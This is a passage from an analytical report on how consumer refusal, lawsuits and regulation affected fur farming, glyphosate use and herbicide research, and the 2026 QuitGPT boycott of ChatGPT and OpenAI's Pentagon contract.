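Humane World for Animals, a campaign group, has published estimates, in millions, of the mink, foxes, raccoon dogs, chinchillas and sables that farms kill for their fur. The totals are sums of the regional figures.

| Region | 2014 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87.0 | 50.4 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| Europe | 43.6 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
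| North America | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Russia | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 139.5 | 95.5 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.5 |

Fur production fell by 85% in ten years, and China accounts for almost two-thirds of the drop. Chinese production fell again in 2025, to 8 million, according to Humane World for Animals' *New investigation of fur farms in China adds to urgency*.

The Chinese figures are the least reliable. Humane Society International's *Alarming animal suffering and zoonotic disease risk exposed on fur farms* puts China's 2014 production at 60 million mink, 14 million raccoon dogs and 13 million foxes. But Faunalytics reports a 2010 forecast of only about 12 million mink for China, which would mean fivefold growth in four years. Hansen also calls the Chinese data very uncertain. If the 2014 figure is too high, both the decline and China's share of it were smaller than they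 appear.

### Too many pelts

The decline began with overproduction. Hansen found that when prices rise, mink farmers produce more two to three years later, and prices then fall within a year. High prices before 2013 led farms around the world to expand, and the extra pelts drove prices down. Danish pelts sold for well over 500 kroner in 2013. By 2020, the average was 149 kroner, almost the same as in 1943, when a krone bought far more.

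China, which had expanded production most, was the first to cut back. Its annual mink production fell from 60 million to 26 million by 2016, according to the animal welfare charity ACTAsia (2019). The best-known fashion houses can't have caused this decline, because most of them had not yet given up fur. Gucci pledged to do so in October 2017, Versace, Burberry and Chanel in 2018, and Prada in 2019.

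But overproduction does not explain why the industry failed to recover. In an ordinary cycle, farmers cut production, prices rise and production expands again. Danish farmers kept production fairly steady from 2015 to 2019, perhaps because they expected this. Worldwide production then fell much further, but prices barely responded. US Department of Agriculture figures in Born Free USA's *The Fur Industry Is a Dying Industry* (2025) show that American farms produced 3.75 million mink pelts worth $117 million in 2015, and 771,200 worth $28.1 million in 2024. The average price rose from about $31 to $36, or 17%, while consumer prices overall rose by about a third. If demand had held steady, such a shortage should have made fur much more expensive, so demand must have fallen nearly as fast as supply.

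### Fashion houses and Asian shoppers

Campaigners say they caused much of this fall in demand. PJ Smith of Humane World for Animals argues that consumer pressure led big brands to drop fur, according to Good Good Good (2025). WellBeing International reports that about 1,500 fashion companies have now done so.

The pledges probably mattered more for their effect on fur's image than for the pelts the houses stopped buying. Gucci's chief executive put its fur sales at about €10 million a year, a tiny part of the company's revenue. Canada Goose's 2021 pledge to give up fur did not directly reduce the number of animals on farms, because the company had trimmed its hoods with coyotes trapped in the wild. But fashion houses influence what cheaper brands make, and as many as half of the animals on fur farms may end up as trim on jackets, hats and gloves. Manufacturers can leave trim off a jacket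 without losing the sale.

Western pledges explain falling demand less convincingly in China, where shoppers bought 80% of the fur garments made there around the peak. ACTAsia found in 2019 that fur was still fashionable in China even though the bubble had burst. The Badger Institute's *Mink pelt output is shrinking* reports that Asian demand remained high while American producers struggled with animal rights campaigns and weaker demand. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the production figures. Chinese manufacturers may have used up old stocks for a few years, but that can't explain a decade of decline. WellBeing International also blames economic downturns in China and Russia, which would have hurt sales of a luxury whatever people thought of fur farming.

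### The Danish cull

In 2020, the coronavirus spread to 290 of Denmark's 1,147 fur farms. The government feared that virus mutations in mink would make vaccines less effective, and on 4 November it ordered farmers to kill every mink in the country. They killed about 15 million animals, according to Sweden Herald's *Denmark to End Mink Farming by 2029 After Pandemic Cull* (2026). That is about an eighth of the worldwide fall in production between 2014 and 2024, though Danish production might well have shrunk anyway.

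Consumers had little to do with the decision. Hansen reports that in a poll just afterwards, 35% of Danes wanted a permanent ban on mink farming and 48% wanted to let it continue after the crisis. He leaves open whether long-standing opposition to fur made politicians more willing to close the industry. Low prices may have made farmers more willing to quit. According to Fur Free Alliance (2023), only 13 of more than 1,200 farmers chose compensation for a temporary closure, while the rest took money to leave permanently.

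### Bans on farming

England and Wales banned fur farming in 2000, and most EU countries have since banned or restricted it. The Netherlands, once the EU's second-largest mink producer, had planned to close its farms by 2024 but brought this forward to 2021 after COVID-19 outbreaks, according to FOUR PAWS. The number of fur farms in the EU fell from 4,350 in 2018 to 1,088 in 2023.

Some countries banned fur farming after it had already ended there. Bulgaria's parliament voted unanimously for a ban in November 2026, but the country's last fur farm had closed in early 2025, according to *Bulgaria Votes to Ban Fur Farming* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026). Such a law can still prevent farms from reopening if prices recover.

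Fur farmers have long warned that European bans would only move production to China. Fur Free Alliance's *Global mink fur production halved in two years* disputes this, reporting that Chinese mink production fell from 9.3 million to 5.8 million between 2020 and 2022, while EU production fell from 18 million to 7.5 million. The figures rule out a wholesale move to China, but some production may still have moved there, since Chinese production might have fallen even further if European farms had stayed open.

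An EU-wide ban on farming could have the same weakness, because European shoppers could still buy fur produced elsewhere unless sales were banned too. In 2023, the Fur Free Europe citizens' initiative gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a ban on both fur farming and the sale of farmed fur. Kubíková's *Fur Farming in the EU* lists three responses the European Commission has considered: banning both, banning farming but still allowing imports, or setting welfare standards for farms.

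The Commission had promised its final response by March 2026. A leaked draft favoured welfare rules for each species over a ban, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026). Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026) reports that diplomats attributed the delay to a disagreement between the offices of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and animal welfare commissioner Olivér Várhelyi. The Commission had still not announced a decision by early December.

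Mink farming in the EU may end before that dispute does, because the EU added mink to its list of invasive species in 2025. Farmers may not keep listed species without an exemption. The ban takes effect in August 2027, with a two-year transition. Denmark had only seven mink farms left when its government decided in October 2026 not to seek an exemption, according to Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd's *Danmark søger ikke om en særordning for mink* (2026). The government cited animal welfare, as campaigners had for decades.

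### Better mink and better cages

Fur farming needs little research compared with medicine or crop science, but Danish farmers paid for some through their cooperative. Breeders selected for larger litters, longer pelts and finer hair. The average litter grew from about three to 5.5 pups between 1945 and 2019. Almost all of the increase came between 1975 and 1995. Western campaigns against fur peaked during part of those two decades, and there is no sign that they discouraged this work.

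Farmers had good reason to continue, because Danish pelts sold for about 20% more than comparable foreign ones, which earned them an extra 13 billion kroner between 2013 and 2020. They also bred American mink into their herds to get the short-haired pelts that buyers wanted. Sceptics would expect this, since the remaining customers shaped the research. The cull then destroyed the breeding stock, and Hansen thinks Denmark could not easily rebuild the chain from research to sales.

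Public criticism probably did lead to some research on animal welfare. It prompted the Danish breeders' association to push for a common European standard, WelFur, whose purpose was to help fur farming survive. University scientists developed ways for inspectors to score housing, feeding, health and behaviour on farms. Hansen believes the standard probably reduced opposition in Denmark. Euractiv's *L’industrie de la fourrure se fracture* (2026) reports that a large fur producer began setting up a rival auction house in 2026 after a dispute over who could use the label. The dispute suggests that sellers consider the label valuable.

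### From acrylic to nettles

Imitation fur is a more promising place to look for redirected research, because a company that gives up fur may need a substitute. A machine makes imitation fur by knitting a fabric backing and catching loose fibres in the loops. Heat can then shrink some of the fibres into a dense undercoat while others stay long, like an animal's outer hairs.

American manufacturers were already selling coats like this in the 1950s, using acrylic fibres such as DuPont's Orlon and related ones such as Union Carbide's Dynel. The coats looked like fur but cost much less, and they were on sale decades before the main campaigns against fur. The fashion houses' pledges therefore can't have created imitation fur, and they didn't require anyone to improve it, whereas Spira demanded that Revlon pay for alternatives to animal tests. A house that gave up mink could buy acrylic from an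 existing mill, switch to sheepskin, which most fur-free policies allow, or design something else.

The pledges could still have helped bring about the newer plant-based materials by giving expensive brands a reason to want better imitation fur. But these materials mainly address a different complaint, that imitation fur is plastic. Humane Society International cites a study it commissioned which found that real fur does more environmental damage than acrylic or polyester, though that finding doesn't help a brand that has also promised to use less plastic.

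In 2019, the imitation fur maker Ecopel and the designer Stella McCartney introduced Koba, which contains Sorona, a polyester that DuPont then made partly from maize sugar. More than a decade earlier, DuPont and the ingredients company Tate & Lyle had spent about $100 million on a factory for Sorona's plant-based ingredient, mainly for uses such as carpets and ordinary clothing. McCartney had refused to use fur since founding her label in 2001. Her refusal helped create a new use for the fibre, but neither it nor the later pledges explain the original investment.

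BioFluff, a start-up that makes imitation fur from nettle, hemp and flax, depends more directly on demand for a substitute. It raised $2.5 million in an early funding round. It advertises its material as free of both animal products and plastic, so its investors may have been counting on customers who avoid animal products or on those who avoid plastic.

The luxury group LVMH has also funded research, although it has never pledged to give up fur. In 2022, it announced that its brand Fendi was working with Imperial College London and the art school Central Saint Martins on a laboratory-grown fibre made of keratin, the protein in hair. LVMH still sells fur, so it has reason to prepare for more bans and fewer willing customers. If that was its motive, expected refusal influenced its research while it still had fur customers, as the market-size effect would predict. But LVMH also presented the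 project as part of a wider search for sustainable materials.

Refusal helped shrink the fur industry once large brands and legislators joined in, though overproduction, weaker Asian demand and a virus caused much of the decline. There is less evidence that refusal changed research. WelFur is the clearest example of such a change. Little work has been done on plant-based fur, and demand for plastic-free materials might have led to it anyway.

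## Glyphosate: consumer pressure, lawsuits and resistant weeds

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the original Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. Farmers buy most of it, so people who object to it can do little as customers except stop spraying their own gardens and avoid food that contains traces of it, as many have tried to do since 2015. In the same years, manufacturers also faced lawsuits, regulatory reviews and weeds that glyphosate no longer killed, any of which could have led them to look for alternatives.

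### How glyphosate came to dominate

Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids and that animals do not have. Monsanto began selling it in 1974. It kills almost any plant, so farmers could not spray it over a growing crop. They used it mainly to clear fields before planting and to control weeds in orchards.

In 1996, Monsanto introduced soybeans with a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme glyphosate normally blocks, one that the herbicide barely affects. Farmers could now spray a whole field and kill the weeds without killing the soybeans. One herbicide could replace several, and farmers could plough less because they no longer needed to bury weeds. Tolerant cotton and maize followed, and by 2015 about 90% of the American crop of all three was tolerant. Monsanto's patent on glyphosate expired in 2000, which allowed other companies to sell cheaper versions.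 By 2014, the world was using about 747,000 tonnes of glyphosate a year, or 18% of all pesticides, according to *Thirty years of glyphosate-resistant crops and weeds* (Alcántara-de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues, 2026).

Some farmers also spray oats and wheat shortly before harvest so the crop dries evenly. This is a minor use, but it leaves more residue in food than spraying before planting, because the grain has already formed.

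### The cancer dispute

In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found sufficient evidence from animals and limited evidence from people. The human evidence came mostly from farm workers with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

IARC ranks the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes at ordinary exposures. Red meat and night shifts are in the same category as glyphosate. Regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the European Food Safety Authority assess the risk to people at likely exposures, and both continued to support approval. Regulators also consider unpublished company studies, which IARC does not use.

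Later research has not ended the dispute. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues cite a large study of people who apply pesticides, which found no link to cancer except a slight increase in one type of leukaemia among the most exposed. But Zhang and colleagues pooled six studies in 2019 and found a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the most exposed groups. Both results concern people who handle the chemical at work, who are exposed to far more of it than people are by eating oats.

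IARC's 2015 finding gave campaigners and lawyers the same argument at the same time, so a later increase in research would not show which group had caused it.

### Breakfast oats

In August 2018, the Environmental Working Group (EWG), an American campaign group, published tests of 45 foods made with conventionally grown oats. It found glyphosate in 43 of them, and 31 exceeded EWG's own limit of 160 parts per billion. EWG based that limit on a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, with an extra margin for children. Those 31 foods were still well below the EPA's legal limit for oats, which is 30,000 parts per billion, almost 200 times as high as EWG's.

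Since 2017, food companies have been able to respond with a "Glyphosate Residue Free" label from the Detox Project, a private certifier. The oat drink maker Oatly is among the companies that have used it. To qualify, a product must have no glyphosate detectable in laboratory tests, usually down to 10 parts per billion. Unlike the organic standard, which controls farming practices, the label covers only residues in the food. A farmer can therefore clear a field with glyphosate before sowing, leave the growing oats unsprayed and still supply a certified product.

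Some large buyers restricted spraying. In 2015, the oat processor Grain Millers stopped buying western Canadian oats that had been sprayed with glyphosate before harvest, though it cited grain quality, not health. Kellogg's later said it would phase out the practice among its wheat and oat suppliers in its main markets by the end of 2025. Farmers could comply by using an older method, cutting the crop and leaving it in rows to dry, so meeting the demand required no new invention, as with hormone-free milk.

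These measures may have reduced residues in particular foods, but they had no visible effect on total farm use. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues conclude that neither the health controversy nor resistant weeds have markedly reduced glyphosate use. The global area of GM crops, most of which tolerate glyphosate, grew from 179 million hectares in 2014 to about 210 million in 2024. This growth was much slower than before, partly because nearly all farmers who could use the main tolerant crops already did. Even in Europe, which grows hardly any of these crops, glyphosate makes up about a third of herbicide use.

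### Verdicts, settlements and the Supreme Court

Lawsuits put much more money at stake. In August 2018, a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but the courts later cut the award to about $20.5 million. The German company Bayer, which had bought Monsanto two months before the verdict, lost two more trials over the next year. In the second of these, a jury awarded a Californian couple $2 billion, which a judge reduced to $87 million. The jury's verdict sent Bayer's shares to a seven-year low, according to Modern Farmer's *In Panic Mode, Bayer-Monsanto Announces $5.6 Billion for New Weed Control* (2019).

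In June 2020, Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle existing Roundup claims and prepare for future ones. In February 2026, it proposed another settlement worth up to $7.25 billion.

In July 2021, Bayer announced that it would remove glyphosate from its US lawn and garden products starting in 2023, "exclusively to manage litigation risk", because home gardeners had brought most of the claims. The change didn't require a new chemical, since the new versions of Roundup used weedkillers already on the market, such as triclopyr and diquat. Farmers could still buy Roundup with glyphosate.

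The US Supreme Court then removed much of the legal threat. John Durnell, a Missouri resident, had won more than $1 million by arguing that Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. On 25 June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law bars such claims if the EPA has approved the label without requiring a warning (Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The majority thought Congress had meant the EPA, not juries, to judge new evidence on pesticide safety, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026).

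Other parts of the US government also supported glyphosate. In February 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to secure its domestic supply, citing national defence. But in a Politico poll that April, nearly seven in ten people wanted tighter limits on pesticides (Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026)).

The EU had come closer to a ban. In 2023 its member states did not reach the required majority for or against glyphosate, so the European Commission renewed the approval until December 2033. The new terms forbid farmers to use glyphosate to dry crops before harvest, the use that food companies had restricted, but they leave the much larger market for weed control open.

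### How weeds became resistant

Monsanto scientists argued in 1996 that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate. A plant would need several mutations at once to resist it strongly, and even weak resistance seemed rare. One estimate put the frequency of resistance mutations in the gene for glyphosate's target enzyme at about one in 20 million. But a 20-hectare field with 100 weed seedlings per square metre contains 20 million plants, so one or two might carry such a mutation. Spraying kills their competitors, and the survivors produce next year's seed.

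Resistance could also build up gradually. Sprayers cover plants unevenly, so a weed with weak resistance can survive a low dose. Its offspring may then acquire a second form of resistance. In horseweed, researchers found that two such traits gave seven and nine times the normal tolerance separately, but 45 times together. Some weeds have acquired more than 100 copies of the gene for the enzyme that glyphosate targets, and they make so much of it that an ordinary dose cannot block it all.

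Researchers reported the first resistant weed, an Australian ryegrass, in the same year Monsanto launched its soybeans. By September 2025, they had found resistance in 62 species, and almost half of the reported cases were in the United States. Tolerant crops made the problem worse because many farmers sprayed the same fields with only glyphosate year after year.

Farmers with resistant weeds have to pay for other products as well, which enlarges the market for new ones. In Brazil, resistant weeds affected at least 26 million hectares in the 2024–25 season, about 55% of the area under grain, according to Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues. They added an estimated $1.34 billion to farmers' costs, not counting lost harvests. Between 2010 and 2020, Brazilian sales of several other herbicides rose by 230% to 2,650%.

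But many of these products are decades old, and some weeds resist them too. Farmers therefore need herbicides that kill weeds in a new way, called a new mode of action, usually by blocking a different enzyme. Resistance to one mode of action often gives no protection against another.

### Why new kinds of herbicide stopped appearing

Until about 1990, companies introduced a herbicide with a new mode of action roughly every three years, but then they introduced none for decades. In *Why have no new herbicide modes of action appeared in recent years?* (2011), Stephen Duke, a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture, blamed much of this on glyphosate's success. He wrote that farmers who had combined several herbicides switched to glyphosate alone, and sales of its rivals fell. Some of the money they had spent on herbicides now went to seed companies as a fee for the tolerance gene. Manufacturers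 expected this to last for decades and saw little point in developing a competitor.

The number of US herbicide patents dropped sharply within five years of the first glyphosate-tolerant soybeans. Companies introduced about 5.5 new active ingredients a year before 2001 and about two a year afterwards. This is another example of the market-size effect, but here the customers who redirected the research were farmers choosing a cheap and effective product.

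Duke also thought that companies had held back on herbicide research because they expected glyphosate-tolerant wheat and rice. The export buyers who refused GM wheat in 2004 therefore unintentionally kept a large market open for other herbicides. Any research this encouraged was not enough to restore the earlier rate of new ingredients.

Glyphosate was not the only cause. Mergers had reduced the number of companies looking for herbicides, and the cost of bringing a pesticide to market rose from $184 million in 2000 to $246 million in 2008. Duke did not try to estimate each factor's effect, but his comparison with other pesticides helps separate glyphosate's effect from the others. Companies kept finding new modes of action for insecticides and fungicides despite similar costs and mergers. In a sample of 2009 patent applications, ten insecticide and ten fungicide applications covered chemicals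 with no obvious known mode of action, compared with only two herbicide applications.

However, Beckie, Ashworth and Flower (2019), in *Herbicide Resistance Management*, report that the introduction of new herbicide modes of action slowed in the 1980s and had stopped by the end of that decade, several years before tolerant soybeans went on sale. Tolerant crops can explain why the lack of new modes of action lasted so long and why the number of patents fell, but not how it began.

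### Bayer's five billion euros

On 14 June 2019, a month after the $2 billion verdict, Bayer promised to spend about €5 billion ($5.6 billion) over ten years on additional ways to control weeds. Pressure over glyphosate seemed to have redirected a great deal of research.

A Bayer spokesman said the pledged money would come from the company's existing crop research budget of €2.5 billion a year, according to the turf-care site Pitchcare. The pledge amounted to €500 million a year, a fifth of that budget. Bayer did not say how much it had already planned to spend on weeds, so the pledge could have meant a large increase or none. Outsiders cannot easily check what it has spent since, because its accounts give research spending for the crop division as a whole.

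News reports connected the pledge to the lawsuits, but Bayer's statement, *We listened. We learned*, did not mention them. Bayer said it had heard concerns from consumers, politicians, farmers and others, but the reasons it gave for the weed research were resistant weeds, occasional misuse of glyphosate and farmers' need for more choice. Bayer had an obvious motive to avoid linking its spending to the cancer claims while appealing the verdicts. It also had reason to appear responsive, because it was preparing for the EU's review of glyphosate.

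The planned work was still mostly about resistance, and a company that had never been sued could have planned the same research. PRovoke Media's *Amid Crisis, Bayer Vows To Find Glyphosate Alternatives* lists research on how weeds become resistant, new modes of action, more precise advice on spraying, and weed control that combines several methods.

Bayer's most important new product so far is icafolin, which breaks up microtubules, the tiny tubes that plant cells need to divide and keep their shape. Treated weeds stop growing but stay green for some time. Bayer says icafolin has the first new mode of action in more than 30 years for killing emerged weeds in large field crops. This is disputable because Penn State Extension's *What's New for Agronomic Weed Control 2026* (2026) places icafolin in an existing herbicide group. Miadowitz (2024), in *Microtubules as target of new herbicides*,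 a thesis written in cooperation with Bayer, found signs that icafolin acts differently from older herbicides that target microtubules, but did not settle how.

Bayer expects to launch icafolin in Brazil in 2028 and has also applied for approval in the EU, the United States and Canada. AgNavigator's *Bayer unveils first new herbicide mode of action in over 30 years* (2025) reports estimated peak annual sales of about €750 million.

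Bayer does not present icafolin as a replacement for glyphosate. Volker Kuehnhold of Bayer called it "a completion of glyphosate" in AgFunderNews' *Icafolin-methyl ‘a completion of glyphosate,’ not a replacement*, and said farmers would usually spray the two together. He said its main purpose was to restore the weed control that farmers had when glyphosate was new. Bayer is also developing crops that tolerate icafolin, according to a company press release of September 2026. If it succeeds, farmers will be able to use icafolin much as they have used glyphosate since 1996.

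Bayer has begun to run glyphosate as a separate business, announcing in July 2026 that a new unit called Ruveon would manage its US glyphosate operations. Morrison (2026), in *Why Bayer is separating glyphosate from its innovation portfolio*, attributes this to Chinese competition, legal risk and the growth of biological products. He does not include consumer refusal among the main reasons.

### Research before and after 2015

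Companies seem to have stepped up their search for alternatives before the 2015 cancer finding, so the finding probably did not set it off. Duke wrote in 2011, more than three years before IARC's decision and nearly seven years before the first Roundup verdict, that the spread of resistant weeds had "apparently" already led companies to invest more in finding herbicides, though the number of patents had not yet risen. Dayan (2019), in *Current Status and Future Prospects in Herbicide Discovery*, reported a flurry of new modes of action and likewise credited resistance with reviving the industry's interest.

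Icafolin's history is less clear. Bayer filed the patents on 11 June 2018, according to Chemrobotics' *NEW ISO CANDIDATE*. That was a year before the pledge, two months before the Johnson verdict and four days after Bayer completed its purchase of Monsanto. The chemists must have found the molecule while Monsanto was still a separate company, so Bayer's defeats in court cannot have prompted the discovery, though they may have encouraged Bayer to keep developing the molecule. The cancer finding came three years before the patents and could have played a part, but Bayer had been competing with Monsanto and had its own reasons to want a new herbicide.

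Bayer's choice of crops and countries for icafolin also suggests that resistant weeds drove its development. American and European shoppers worried mainly about oats and wheat, and food companies restricted pre-harvest spraying. If shoppers' concerns had guided the research, companies might have looked for better ways to dry grain or for herbicides to replace glyphosate altogether. Bayer instead designed icafolin to work alongside glyphosate and chose to launch it in Brazil, where resistant weeds are a severe problem for soybean farmers.

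Companies that faced no Roundup lawsuits were also working on new herbicides. Japan's Mitsui Chemicals Agro developed cyclopyrimorate for rice fields, where weeds had become resistant to a different group of herbicides. This suggests that resistance can justify the research without pressure from courts or consumers.

Consumers have more plausibly influenced the development of weed control without chemicals. Companies are developing robots that pull up weeds and machines that kill them with lasers. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues, who include Duke, attribute such work to both public dislike of chemicals and the declining effectiveness of herbicides, but do not estimate how much each contributes. Likely customers for these machines include organic growers, who cannot use glyphosate, and conventional farmers whose weeds now survive spraying.

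The Durnell ruling may make it easier to separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of resistant weeds, because it weakened the legal threat to Bayer but left resistant weeds as common as before. If Bayer now cuts its weed research while competitors maintain theirs, the lawsuits probably influenced research more than the dates suggest. If spending stays steady across the industry, resistance will look even more like the main cause.

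## What refusing AI has changed so far

Organised refusal of AI is much younger than the campaigns against fur or GM food. The largest campaign so far, QuitGPT, began in early February 2026 and asks people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. An effect on research could take years to show, but sales, company decisions and laws can change sooner.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT started in response to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. Public records showed that each had given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers, who describe themselves on QuitGPT's website as democracy activists, also object to US immigration authorities screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

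In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers speak out, the organisers set two conditions for ending the boycott. OpenAI's executives must stop donating to Trump and to the tech industry's political funds, and the company must refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers said they were "not an anti-AI movement". OpenAI could meet both conditions and still develop the same models.

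The QuitGPT campaign grew fastest after a dispute over military AI. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The talks broke down on 27 February, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (FOX 4, 2026, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). QuitGPT had claimed 700,000 participants before the agreement (Tom's Guide, *QuitGPT is going viral*). It claimed 2.5 million about a week afterward and four million by June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

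These totals mix very different acts. The 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or only shared a post about the boycott. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports the campaign's claim that 1.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. But a few days earlier, Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* gave the same number for people who had taken any kind of action, so an older total may have been repeated as a count of cancellations. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations.

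Even if 2.5 million people took part, they would be about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. If 1.5 million people cancelled subscriptions at $20 a month, OpenAI would lose at most $360 million a year, less than 3% of its reported 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. With 200,000 cancellations, the loss would be $48 million. The organisers also say they cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but the company had no public share price at the time, so that figure can only be an estimate based on the cancellations.

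### What the app data show

Independent figures confirm that many people reacted to the Pentagon agreement. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. The organisers put the rise at almost 600%. One-star reviews of the app rose by 775% on the same day.

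These percentages are large partly because few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday, but weekend use is probably lower anyway, and the fall was only 2% compared with the previous week. On the Monday, the number of daily users worldwide rose by 3%.

In relative terms, Claude gained far more than ChatGPT lost. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January and reached first place a month later. On 2 March, Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, so a large gain for Claude could be a barely noticeable loss for ChatGPT.

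The effect lasted longer than the Goya buycott's, but it weakened. According to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Because ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, each user was only about 30% more likely to uninstall the app that month.

ChatGPT's growth slowed during these months, from 168% a year in January to 78% in April, but the boycott can't explain all of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, when QuitGPT had barely begun. People were leaving for Google's Gemini and other rivals that had become good enough to replace it.

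QuitGPT encouraged people to switch to other chatbots. Its website recommends some small and open-source ones but adds that "even Claude or Gemini are better than ChatGPT". Anthropic and Google both develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available. Someone who replaces a $20 ChatGPT subscription with a $20 Claude subscription has refused one company but left the frontier AI industry's total revenue unchanged. In the two days around the Pentagon agreement, Claude's daily revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% and then by another 25%.

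Moving money between developers could still affect research if those developers spend it differently. A customer might switch to Anthropic because they think it does more to make AI safe. But the companies differ less on military work than the dispute suggested. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts from July 2025 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each agreed to build AI prototypes for the American armed forces for up to $200 million.

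### The contract OpenAI rewrote

Of the four outcomes, lost sales are the easiest to attribute to QuitGPT. OpenAI also changed part of its plan within three days, which may be a more important result.

The first version of the agreement, set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics saw a gap in this wording, because the government can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant, and such data might not count as private. On 2 March, OpenAI published new clauses that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically mention personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency,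 would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not yet signed it. Altman told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Altman also faced pressure from OpenAI's employees. As The Decoder notes, they had questioned the deal in public, and he first wrote his message about the new clauses for them. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce and can easily find work at a rival, so a few resignations may worry a company's leaders more than many cancelled subscriptions. Journalists and civil liberties groups were also criticising the contract. QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters took place on 3 March, after the company had announced the changes.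 The speed of the reversal fits King's finding that boycotts work through publicity, but there is no way to tell how much of this publicity came from the boycott.

The concession was also narrow. The new clauses did not change the terms on weapons, and the ban on "intentional" surveillance may not cover information about Americans that the Pentagon collects while looking for something else. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled statements had raised more doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted. OpenAI kept the contract. In May, it was among seven companies that signed agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", the German broadcaster DW reported. Google and Microsoft also signed, and Anthropic was left out.

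In September, a new dispute arose over what the Pentagon had asked for. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on a contract document Biddle obtained, which called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a military command. OpenAI said this was an early draft and it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. A related document has signatures dated 6 February, three weeks before the agreement that caused the backlash, so the dispute doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept its promises of 2 March. But the request does show that a customer tried to influence how a model behaves, which QuitGPT never attempted.

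The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. A judge in California had found a parallel measure illegal during the summer. Consumers rewarded Anthropic for its position, but the Pentagon, a much larger customer, punished the company for it.

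### Bregman's case for an easy boycott

The best-known advocate of QuitGPT is Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian and writer. He argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, he writes that the great boycotts worked because almost anyone could choose a different coffee or beer, not because millions of people became heroic activists. Cancelling ChatGPT takes seconds, and other chatbots do much the same job. QuitGPT adds that making an example of one company would discourage other executives from getting close to Trump.

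A broader campaign running at the same time suggests he is right that campaigns struggle when they ask for too much. "Resist and Unsubscribe", led by the marketing professor Scott Galloway, asked people to leave Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as well. Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas, doubted it would work because people rely on these companies for so many everyday tasks. According to QuitGPT's organisers, Galloway later concentrated on ChatGPT.

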